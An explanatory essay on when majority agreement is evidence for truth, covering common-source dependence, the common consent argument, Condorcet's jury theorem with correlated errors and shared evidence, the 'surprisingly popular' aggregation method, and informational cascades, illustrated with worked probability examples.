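# Why majority endorsement makes false beliefs persistent, and how the evidence of expert minorities is received

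## What does it mean to treat majority endorsement as decisive?

A belief has majority endorsement when most members of a stated group hold it. People rely on majority endorsement every day to answer questions of fact, often with good reason, and philosophers, psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied when it deserves trust. People treat it as decisive when they let it settle the question, so that evidence about the matter itself no longer changes their conclusion.

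Suppose a driver is about to leave for town when ten neighbours tell her that the bridge is closed. Nine of them heard it from the tenth, Ruth, who saw a barrier when she passed at seven that morning, so all ten reports rest on one observation. The barrier may have stood across the footpath rather than the road.

### Ten reports and one barrier

Someone who takes the long way round because ten people think the bridge is closed is relying on what the psychologist Robert Cialdini, in his book *Influence*, calls social proof, which means taking what others believe or do as evidence of what is true or right. In a study described by the W. P. Carey School of Business (2007), Cialdini found that hotel guests reused their towels more readily when the sign mentioned that most guests in that room had done so than when it appealed to the environment. What most people do comes close to determining what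 is right in hotel manners, but whether a bridge is open does not depend on what anyone thinks.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two ways a group can influence a person. Under informational influence, she moves towards the group's view because it seems likely to be correct, and under normative influence, she does so to be accepted or to avoid punishment. The driver who makes the detour because her neighbours are probably right is under informational influence. If she doubts Ruth's eyesight but agrees aloud at the gate to avoid spoiling the morning, the influence is normative. The two often occur together. In a variant of Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, Deutsch and Gerard found that people repeated a group's errors less often when they sat behind partitions and answered by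 pressing a button.

The driver should worry most that the ten reports have a common source, which is one piece of evidence or one informant that many people's agreement rests on. The reports lack independence, which is the degree to which people reached a view from separate evidence, so that one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. If Ruth misread the barrier, all ten are wrong. Reports can share a source even without hearsay. Mercier and Morin (2019), in *Majority rules*, give the example of two friends who both call an acquaintance rude after watching him snap at the same waiter on the same evening. Although each friend saw it herself, the two together can report little more than one could alone.

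Suppose a neighbour who has gone to look is four times as likely to report a closure when the bridge is closed as when it is open. Ruth's report multiplies the odds of a closure by 4. Matching reports from ten neighbours who had each gone to look, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would multiply the odds by 4 to the tenth power, a little over a million. If nine of the ten only repeat what Ruth told them, the factor is still 4.

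It stays at 4 if the nine would have repeated anything Ruth told them. In *Consensus Gentium*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011) describes a group that all give 138 as the answer to a maths problem, where one person did the calculation and the rest copied. He writes that in this case "the numbers drop out". Drawing on a distinction of Jennifer Lackey's, Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, imagines a class that copied an answer because it made mathematical sense to them and the student who produced it was good at maths. Their agreement should raise confidence in the answer. Both conclusions follow from asking how likely the agreement would have been if the claim were false. A neighbour who knows that Ruth exaggerates, and who would have dismissed a doubtful story, adds some evidence by repeating this one.

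A photograph of the barrier is first-order evidence, because it bears directly on the bridge. News that Ruth had left her glasses at home is higher-order evidence, because it bears on how reliable a judgement is, and only through that on the matter judged. Oktar and Lombrozo's *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs* illustrates the difference with a student who learns, after a psychology exam, that her essay credited a book to the wrong author and that someone had drugged her before the exam. Both discoveries should lower her hopes of a perfect mark, but the drug has no bearing on who wrote the book.

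The mere fact that others agree or disagree is mostly higher-order evidence, though Oktar and Lombrozo allow that it is often a mix of both kinds. On Kelly's account, this is because other people's beliefs substitute for evidence one has not seen and also help one check one's interpretation of evidence one has seen. Once the driver is at the barrier, she no longer needs a substitute for seeing it, but other people's beliefs are still somewhat useful as a check because she could misread the notice.

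### Outnumbered by whom?

"Most people" means little until someone names the group, and people arguing about experts and majorities often switch groups without noticing. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe. In one case, the public is sure it is unsafe, but nearly all the engineers who have inspected it disagree. The public then opposes an expert consensus, which is agreement among nearly all who have the relevant training and evidence, whatever the public thinks. In a second case, the public has no opinion and most of the engineers judge the bridge safe, but two who tested the bolts disagree, so the division is within the profession. In a third, the public has adopted the view of most engineers, and both groups disagree with the two who tested the bolts. An "expert minority" is a group of people with relevant evidence or skill who are outnumbered by the public or by their own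 profession. All three cases include one, which is one reason people confuse them.

When the public disagrees with an expert consensus, an outsider can rank the two sides by their training. Braddock's example is creationism. Even if 90% of humanity believed it, that would be poor evidence about the origin of species, because the scientists who study the subject disagree. But experts' views do not always outweigh the majority's. In Kelly's example, one observer has watched ten draws from an urn of black and white marbles, and another has watched six. The first should still shift her estimate towards the second's, and her own estimate should count for less as more people who have each watched six draws join them. If there are twenty such people and no two observers saw the same draw, she has seen 10 of the 130 draws, or under 8%. A large lay majority could outweigh the experts in the same way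 if each member had separate relevant experience, but it is hard to see what that experience would be for the origin of species.

When members of a profession disagree, their training doesn't show which side to trust, because both sides have it. Siding with the profession then means following its majority, which again raises the worry that the majority's views aren't independent. The historian Thomas Kuhn traced agreement in the natural sciences to a shared education in the prevailing framework, and Kelly recalls that many readers took Kuhn to be undermining the value of that agreement. Braddock would reply that scientists' agreement still counts, even though they influence one another all the time, provided they examine what they accept.

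When the public has adopted the profession's view, its agreement adds almost no evidence, because it got the view from the profession. But it can add considerable pressure on dissenters. The two engineers who tested the bolts now face opposition from neighbours as well as colleagues, and a bystander who judges by numbers sees a far larger majority, even though it relies on the same inspections.

These differences matter when people argue from examples. A story about a lone scientist who turned out to be right describes a disagreement within a profession. It is no evidence that the public is right to reject what nearly the whole profession accepts.

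### "Most people believe it, so it is true"

The fact that a majority believes something does not deductively prove it true. A deductive argument is valid only if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true, and Braddock concedes that strong majorities have believed that the heavens circle the earth. This mistake is usually called the appeal to popularity. Matheson also calls it *argumentum ad populum* and the bandwagon fallacy in *The Common Consent Argument*.

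Yet in practice everyone treats other people's beliefs as some evidence. In an example of Kelly's, a householder who thinks the recycling will be collected tomorrow sees every other bin on the block at the kerb this morning. She puts hers out, and she is right to. Kelly treats her reasoning as an inference to the best explanation, in which a belief's popularity supports it only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why it is popular. Matheson considers the rival explanations. The neighbours might all have mistaken the day of the week, a prankster might have sent them false notices, or they might want the bins emptied so badly that they have convinced themselves collection is today. None of these is as good as the ordinary explanation that collection is today.

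Kelly also describes a case where the inference from agreement to truth fails. A man frames his butler so skilfully that everyone else reasonably concludes the butler is guilty. The man gets no evidence of guilt from their unanimity, because he knows his frame-up produced it.

The same idea has a probabilistic form. The support that popularity gives to a claim *p* depends on a ratio:

P(most people believe *p*, if *p* is true) ÷ P(most people believe *p*, if *p* is false)

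A ratio above 1 raises the probability of *p*. If the belief would have spread just as easily were it false, the ratio is 1, and the belief's spread is no evidence that it is true. The ratio doesn't include how probable *p* was beforehand or what other evidence exists, so a fair inductive argument can still fall far short of settling the question. Braddock gives the example of a witness who saw the housekeeper commit the crime while everyone else blames the butler. The general opinion is some evidence that the butler did it, but what the witness saw outweighs it.

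Philosophers worked most of this out while debating belief in God. The argument from common consent treats the fact that nearly everyone believes in God as a reason to think God exists. Kelly finds the argument in Plato's *Laws*, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God*, Rudolf Eisler's dictionary of philosophy ranked it fifth in importance among the so-called proofs. Its classic statement is in Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, where Velleius, a follower of Epicurus, argues that no authority, custom or law established belief in the gods, and that "a belief which all men by nature share must necessarily be true".

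Cotta, who answers him, is a high priest and says he believes in the gods, but he calls the argument inconclusive and untrue. He asks how Velleius knows what foreign peoples believe. He also points out that denying the gods is difficult in a public assembly but easy in private company. Athens banished Protagoras and burned his books because he had written that he could not say whether the gods exist, and Cotta supposes that this example has since kept many people from professing atheism. He suspects what is now called preference falsification, stating in public a view one does not hold in private because of social pressure. When enough people do this, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think. The premise "most people believe it" may then be false even though everyone in the group would vouch for it.

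In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill called the opinion of mankind "second-hand evidence", of little weight to anyone able to examine the reasons behind it. Kelly thinks Mill gives it too little weight, since a thinker who has examined all the reasons may still have misjudged them. Recent defenders of the argument from common consent no longer claim that it proves God's existence. In *The Consensus Gentium Argument*, Meierding (1998) applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and concluded that the argument is a valid inductive one. Kelly makes the still more modest claim that widespread belief in God may be significant evidence, which other evidence could outweigh.

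Kelly considers the bridge objection the strongest. Religious belief has spread largely through mutual influence and common sources, and nobody thinks the case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. Defenders can answer that isolated peoples arrived at similar beliefs, and that believers keep the belief despite a lifetime of chances to drop it. Braddock, who estimates that around 90% of the world's population believes in a supreme creator or governor, goes further. He argues that research in the cognitive science of religion finds a natural disposition towards such a belief, so it does not trace back to a few original sources.

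The problem with that reply is that a disposition all human minds share could lead them all astray together, just as Ruth's mistake would, and errors that occur together are not independent. Kelly suspects that an inborn belief would be weaker evidence than one people acquire from experience, because evolution might explain why people hold it whether or not it is true. Braddock answers that critics must show the disposition to be unreliable without assuming that there is no God. That may be right, but anyone who uses the agreement as evidence must likewise show that it would have been less likely if the belief were false.

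### Two claims to test

Complaints about majority opinion tend to conflate the claim that people give majorities too much credence with the claim that majority support makes false beliefs last longer.

Whether people treat majority endorsement as decisive is disputed, and much of the evidence suggests that they don't. In their review of experiments, Mercier and Morin found that people usually put too much weight on their own opinion and too little on the majority's, even when they have no reason to think themselves more competent. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Participants also consistently underestimated how likely an assembly's majority was to have picked the better of two options. Oktar and Lombrozo describe a study of 96 controversies in which people learned how many others disagreed with them, on average about 25% more than they had assumed. About 75% did not change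 their beliefs at all. However, several of those controversies concerned morality or religion, where keeping a belief that many others reject is not obviously a mistake. Most research of this kind also comes from the United States. Mercier and Morin focused on private answers, so people may still defer to the majority in public.

Whether someone overweights a majority also depends on how much evidence that majority provides. A driver who raises her odds for a claim twentyfold because ten neighbours told her it was true has trusted them too much if all ten were repeating what Ruth said, and far too little if each of them went to look. People could easily undervalue majorities in general and still overvalue those that rely on a single source.

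The second claim can be true even if the first is false. Kelly notes that if every member of a group makes the same mistake in a calculation, each of them ought to become more confident of the wrong result when they compare answers. Their agreement is real, though misleading, evidence for that result, and nobody has given it too much weight. Similarly, in an information cascade, each person sensibly follows earlier choices and ignores their private evidence, so no new evidence becomes visible to others. Fear of the neighbours can also help a false belief persist.

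A false belief's survival does little to show that majority endorsement sustains it, because people cling to unpopular beliefs too, as most participants in the study of 96 controversies did. It is more useful to compare false beliefs that face equally good contrary evidence but differ in how many people hold them. The form of the contrary evidence also matters. Mercier and Morin report that on logical problems, one person with the right answer and good arguments for it nearly always prevails over a group that agrees on a wrong one. Such problems have an answer that others can recognise as correct once someone explains it. The engineers who tested the bolts may have no comparable proof to show the people on the street.

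## When is the agreement of many people evidence that they are right?

Ten neighbours who have each gone to look at a bridge provide better evidence than one, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem, which applies to a group voting between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that all members have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that each member is right or wrong independently of the others. Under those assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty.

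### From 60% to 98%

If three people are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. A majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation gives about 75% for a group of 11 and about 98% for a group of 101.

The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the share of correct votes in a large group will be close to 60%, and a majority needs only a little over 50%. Even a tiny bias is enough if the group is big. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would produce a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987.

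The theorem also implies that if each person does worse than chance, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2%. Anyone who cites the theorem in favour of a popular belief therefore has to show that people do better than chance on that question.

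If Condorcet's assumptions held for real electorates, modern democracies would almost always answer yes-or-no questions of fact correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) suggests reading theorems with this conclusion as arguments against their own premises. It keeps the more modest idea that larger groups tend to be more reliable than smaller ones. Independence is the assumption that causes the most trouble.

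### What correlation costs

The cost of shared error is easiest to see when people estimate a number, such as the length of a bridge, and someone averages their answers. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* estimates is *n* times as precise as a single one, where precision means one divided by the variance. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the average is only as precise as that of this many independent people:

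n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

When *r* is 0, the formula gives *n*, and when *r* is 1, it gives one person, however many took part. A correlation of 0.1 is weak, since one person's error then accounts for only 1% of the variation in another's. But 1,000 people whose errors correlate at 0.1 count as only 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about ten. A million would also count as about ten, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. Averaging removes the errors peculiar to each person but leaves the error they share. If the correlation fell to 0.01, the original 1,000 people would count as about 91, so finding people who err differently helps far more than finding more people.

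That formula is for averages. In a vote, a shared influence matters if it is strong enough to tip the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each person copies an opinion leader with some probability. If everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when judging alone, and each follower copies the leader one time in ten, then a follower is still right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 when the leader is wrong, so a large enough crowd will outvote the leader's mistake. If followers copy one time in five, that probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a large crowd goes wrong whenever the leader does. The crowd is then right 60% of the time, like the leader alone, even though four-fifths of its votes are independent judgements.

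### One body of evidence

People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. All the jurors find the hair compelling evidence of guilt, and adding more jurors doesn't correct the mistake.

In Condorcet's model, each juror's vote depends directly on whether the defendant is guilty, as if each had inspected the scene separately. In Dietrich and List's model, guilt or innocence affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' remaining errors are independent, because they are only errors in interpreting it. But the votes are not independent given only the defendant's guilt or innocence, as Condorcet assumed. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty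 and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit as well.

Dietrich and List prove that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose the evidence favours the correct verdict in 80% of trials, and each juror interprets it as an ideal observer would 60% of the time. A juror can be right by reading sound evidence correctly or by reading misleading evidence incorrectly, so one juror is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The last column of the table shows the result for larger juries.

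| Jurors | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Same evidence, sound in 80% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

If these jurors were each right 56% of the time and independent, 1,001 of them would reach the correct verdict more than 99.9% of the time, but when they share evidence, a jury of any size is right at most 80% of the time. Even a unanimous guilty vote by an enormous jury might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, such a vote would raise the probability of guilt to only about 80%.

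A crowd is therefore no more reliable than its common source. Extra people help it to interpret the source correctly, but they can't correct errors in the source itself. The exception is when each new person brings new evidence, for example if several doctors run separate tests on one patient. Even then, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, something about the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable.

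People's judgments can be swayed by shared influences other than evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to one another. The economists could still all be wrong because published figures made the banks look healthier than they were, or because they had all learned the same faulty theory. Bad weather that gave them all a headache could also lead them all to make mistakes.

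Considering one situation at a time, with its evidence, theories and weather held fixed, can restore independence. But there may be no reason to think people do better than chance in that situation. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on security footage. Jurors will rarely get this case right, and one who does may not have been paying attention. Across all trials, jurors may well be right more often than not, but then their votes aren't independent, because they tend to go wrong in the same trials. Each of Condorcet's assumptions is plausible for some way of grouping the cases, but hardly ever for the same one. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

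The 40% column applies to the trials with misleading evidence. In these trials, one juror has a fair chance of reaching the truth by luck, but a majority vote of 101 jurors has almost none, because a large vote cancels out individual mistakes, including those that lead a juror to the right answer.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem allows for such cases. They assume only that people's accuracy exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are then more reliable on the whole, but their reliability levels off below certainty unless people are more likely to be right than wrong in every situation. The limit is the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. Where misleading situations outnumber favourable ones, even this weaker assumption fails, and a larger group can do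 worse than a smaller one. Discussion also has a different value in this model than in Condorcet's. It makes people's evidence more alike, which makes them less independent, but it can also make each of them more likely to be right.

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, rejects all arguments from independent agreement, including the jury theorem. He objects that a scientist could repeat one experiment with trivial changes, treat the results as independent given that the hypothesis is true, and so greatly increase its support with hardly any work. Strong support takes scientists more work than that. But this seems to be an objection to assuming independence where there is none. Ten readings from one faulty thermometer share the same error, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Hudson suggests that overlooked common causes may explain the problem, and adds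 that once one allows for them, it is an open question whether the procedures do better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann agree with him on that point.

### Numbers against knowledge

Hudson recalls that Descartes thought one person was more likely than many to discover a difficult truth. The number of people needed to outweigh one better-informed person depends on how much more that person knows.

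Suppose that two answers start out equally likely, and that an expert is right 90% of the time whichever is true. Her opinion multiplies the odds of the answer she gives by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Someone who is right 55% of the time multiplies them by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22. If eleven such people agree on the other answer, and their errors are independent, they multiply its odds by this factor eleven times, or slightly more than 9 in total, which roughly balances the expert's opinion.

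Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each person has a weight of log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the person is right. The expert's weight is 2.20 and each of the others' is 0.20. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero, so no number of such people could outweigh the expert. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, and their agreement with a claim is a reason to believe the opposite.

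When people are equally accurate and independent, only the margin between the two sides matters. A split of 61 to 50 among people who are right 55% of the time is worth as much as eleven votes to none. Correlated errors reduce the value of a margin. If 1,000 of these people all disagreed with the expert, but their errors correlated at 0.1 and they counted for about ten, she would still narrowly outweigh them. (This is only a rough guide, since the formula for correlated errors is for averages.)

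Ordinary voting ignores these differences in weight. The expert is right 90% of the time when she decides alone, but if she votes with two people who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right only about 75% of the time, because the other two can outvote her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unequal competence is the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable. It doesn't follow that a few experts should rule, and the entry mentions the objection that nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt.

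Even when experts are equally competent, the majority may not have the better evidence. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, notes that the jury theorem treats an expert's "yes" as exactly as reliable as her "no", but for many real experts one answer is more reliable than the other. Suppose that each of three specialists, judging independently, detects a disease in 40% of the patients who have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those who don't. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, each specialist is right 67.5% of the time. A "yes" multiplies the odds of disease by 0.4 ÷ 0.05, or 8, while a "no" multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63. If one specialist says yes and two say no, the odds rise from even to about 3.2 to 1 (8 × 0.63 × 0.63), so the patient probably has the disease even though most of the specialists said no.

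One engineer's report of a crack in a bolt may deserve more weight than the reports of two equally good engineers who found nothing, if engineers easily miss cracks but rarely see ones that aren't there.

### Do followers add any weight?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that, in Lahno's summary, further experts who confirm a claim make it more credible if they are sufficiently reliable and independent. But many people who agree with an expert are repeating what she told them. Goldman considered a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Like neighbours who would repeat anything Ruth told them, these followers add nothing to his word. What a follower adds depends on this ratio:

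P(follower agrees, if the source believes *p* and *p* is true) ÷ P(follower agrees, if the source believes *p* and *p* is false)

For the guru's followers, both probabilities are 1, and so is the ratio. The ratio is above 1 for the more discerning followers Jennifer Lackey has in mind, who would reject a doubtful report. Suppose that each of the nine neighbours who heard about the bridge from Ruth would repeat 90% of her true reports and 70% of her false ones. Each neighbour then multiplies the odds of a closure by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. If they assess Ruth independently, the nine together multiply the odds by about 9.6. With the factor of 4 from Ruth's own report, the total is about 38, compared with about a million for ten people who had each gone to look.

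Independence matters as much for their assessments as it did for first-hand reports. If all nine trust Ruth because of the same reputation, they will all accept the same false reports. In an information cascade, people can stop assessing reports altogether.

David Coady has defended even followers who never question their source, because they may have chosen the source well. A newcomer to the village who doesn't know whether Ruth is reliable can learn something from the nine people who trust her. Goldman's ratio leaves this out because it treats the source's reliability as already known. Goldman's point and Coady's are compatible, and which applies depends on what the outsider already knows about the source.

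Coady's defence has limits. If people choose whom to follow for charm or family ties, a large following is poor evidence of reliability. Even if they choose well, followers who don't filter can only show that Ruth is reliable. No matter how many of them there are, they can't make a closure more probable than her own report would make it to someone who already knew how reliable she was.

### Asking people what others will say

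Giving more weight to people who know more requires identifying them first. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that avoids this step. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which the researchers call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

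Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large and historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of a group say yes, but on average people predict that 86% will. "No" gets 40% of the votes when the group predicted only 14%, so the method selects "no".

To see why this should work, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. People know both figures but not whether it is the capital. Each person will predict a share between 60% and 90%, depending on how confident they are that it is. If it isn't, the actual share is 60%, so the average prediction is too high. More generally, an answer gets more votes if it is true than it would if it were false, and predictions fall between those two shares, so people on average underestimate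 the vote for the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers and an unlimited number of ideally rational respondents, provided that not everyone votes for the correct answer.

In their survey, people who thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania expected almost everyone to agree, while those who disagreed expected to be outnumbered. Prelec told MIT's news office that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention".

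Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest say no with a confidence of 5/6. The right answer is "no" to one question and "yes" to the other. Since the votes and confidences are identical, no rule that relies on them alone can get both right. The predictions, however, differ between the questions. When "no" is right, people who vote yes expect 6/7 of others to say yes, and people who vote no expect 5/7, both above the actual two-thirds. When "yes" is right, the two groups expect 1/2 and 1/4, both below it.

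The surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The art prices show how a majority can do worse than its average member. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each of them. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

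However, the questions favoured the method. The statements about capitals always named the state's most populous city, which invites the mistake people make about Philadelphia. The researchers also chose the general knowledge questions so that majorities in earlier trials had been wrong on about half of them. The method made 48% fewer errors than majority voting on the capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a fairly even split. The economist Aurelien Baillon told MIT that when people guess at random what others think, the method returns the majority's answer.

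Later tests on future events have been less impressive. *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) reported that the method beat every alternative they tried on a season of American football. A corrigendum by Lee and colleagues corrected a coding error and reduced the method's score from 174 correct games out of 256 to 170, slightly below the score of a simple majority vote among the same self-described experts.

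In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three further studies and registered their plans in advance. The table gives the share of outcomes that each method predicted correctly, alongside results from the statistical forecasting site FiveThirtyEight.

| Who made the predictions | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
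|---|---|---|---|
| Students, on 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Students with the best scores on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Online workers, on 110 election races | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Workers with perfect scores on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Knowledgeable basketball fans, on 465 games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

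Among people who had shown they knew the subject, the method beat the majority by one to three percentage points. In the other groups, its results ranged from slightly better than the majority's to clearly worse. One likely reason for the small gains is that nobody can know the result of a future game the way some people know about Harrisburg, so there is less hidden knowledge to find. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the evidence people have. If that evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be false, and the limit Dietrich and List identified still applies.

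Other researchers have adapted the idea. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends it from single answers to ranked lists, and *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) develops a related method for probability forecasts. However, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the original method did worse than a majority vote at combining answers from AI language models.

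The method also relies on people having a reasonable idea of what others believe. Before a game between the Cleveland Browns and the Pittsburgh Steelers, Lee and colleagues' participants expected 20% of the group to pick the Browns. In fact 22% did, so the method selected the Browns, who lost. The method could select a fringe belief in the same way. If 10% of a town believed a hoax and the townspeople guessed that 5% did, the hoax would be the surprisingly popular answer.

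## How can a majority settle on a falsehood when everyone reasons sensibly?

People with separate, honest evidence can still agree on something false if they decide one after another and see what earlier people chose but not their evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this pattern, called an informational cascade, can form even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

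### Three doctors and a coin

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the model with three people called Ann, Bob and Carol. They could be the first of many doctors who decide in turn whether to prescribe a new drug. Before anyone tries it, the drug is as likely to work as not. Each doctor has tried it privately, and each result has a two-in-three chance of being right. The doctors know what earlier doctors decided but not what results they got.

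Ann has only her own result, so she follows it. If she prescribes the drug, everyone can infer that her result was good.

Bob prescribes too if his result was good. If it was bad, it exactly cancels Ann's good one, and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that Ann and Bob have both prescribed the drug. Ann's result must have been good, and Bob's probably was, although he may have had a bad result and tossed a coin. If the drug works, the probability that both prescribe it is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2), or 5/9. If it doesn't, the probability is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 2/9. Their choices therefore make the odds 2.5 to 1 that the drug works. If Carol's own result was bad, the odds halve to 1.25 to 1, which still favours the drug, so she prescribes it whatever her result was.

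The fourth doctor, Dan, learns nothing from Carol's choice, because she would have prescribed the drug whatever her own result. He is in the same position as she was, so he also prescribes it, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had both rejected the drug, everyone after them would have rejected it for the same reason. If they had disagreed, their results must have been opposite, so Carol would have been in Ann's position and Dan in Bob's.

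Now suppose the drug works. The first two doctors start a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9. They start neither with probability 2/9, in which case the next two doctors have the same chances. Correct cascades therefore outnumber wrong ones by 5 to 2, so 2/7 of cascades, or about 29%, are wrong. The probability that ten doctors decide without starting a cascade is about 1 in 1,800.

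A doctor who relied on her own result would be wrong 1/3 of the time. A thousand predecessors reduce her risk of error only from 1/3 to 2/7, or by about five percentage points. If the doctors published their results instead, the conclusion supported by most of 101 results would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

In a wrong cascade against a drug that works, about two-thirds of the later doctors have good results and still refuse to prescribe it. Their combined results are overwhelming evidence that they are mistaken, but none of them can see those combined results. A doctor who rejects the drug despite a good result thinks the chance that she is right is only about 56%. An outsider who sees only that they all reject the drug can't tell how unsure they are.

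The order of the results also matters. Everyone prescribes the drug if the first four results are good, good, bad and bad, but nobody does if the same four come in the order bad, bad, good and good.

The 29% figure depends on people flipping a coin when their evidence is evenly balanced. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that people in this position follow their own result. Bob's choice then always reveals what he found, and wrong cascades become rarer.

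| Accuracy of each private result | Wrong when deciding alone | Wrong cascades, ties settled by a coin | Wrong cascades, ties settled by own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 31% |
| 67% | 33% | 29% | 20% |
| 75% | 25% | 19% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

If Bob slightly overrates his own result, he never tosses the coin, which has the same effect as the second tie rule. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that, on average, this improves every decision from Carol's onwards.

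A slightly better-informed leader, by contrast, can make things worse. If everyone knows that Ann's results are a little more reliable than theirs, Bob and everyone else follow her even when their own results disagree. The whole profession then relies on one doctor's result and is wrong almost 33% of the time instead of 29%. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from most junior to most senior, which reduced this kind of influence.

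### What a million followers add

When Carol makes her decision, the odds that the drug works are 2.5 to 1 for anyone who knows only what the doctors chose. After a million more doctors have prescribed it, the odds are still 2.5 to 1. Each of those doctors would have prescribed the drug whether or not it worked, so their choices add no evidence that it works.

This makes a cascade fragile. It gets no stronger as more people join in. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity does get harder to break as it spreads when people conform because others punish dissent. Suppose a public trial that is right nine times in ten reports that the drug fails. The odds in the drug's favour fall from 2.5 to about 0.28, and even a doctor with a good result of her own should stop prescribing it. A negative public result no more reliable than one doctor's own would lower the odds only to 1.25, but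 that would be enough for doctors to go back to acting on their own results, which would make their choices informative again.

Occasional public evidence therefore makes cascades much more likely to be correct. With private results that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that 81% of cascades are correct if no results are published. The figure rises to 86% if an average of one result is published per 1,000 decisions, and to 98% if ten are. Weak evidence released before anyone has decided is riskier, because it can start a cascade by itself.

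They cite a possible real case, a New Mexico village whose 84 maize growers learned of a hybrid seed with three times the yield of the old one. None grew it in 1945, 60% did by 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. But many of them had presumably eaten the new maize by then, and shared experience of a bad taste would explain the reversal without any cascade.

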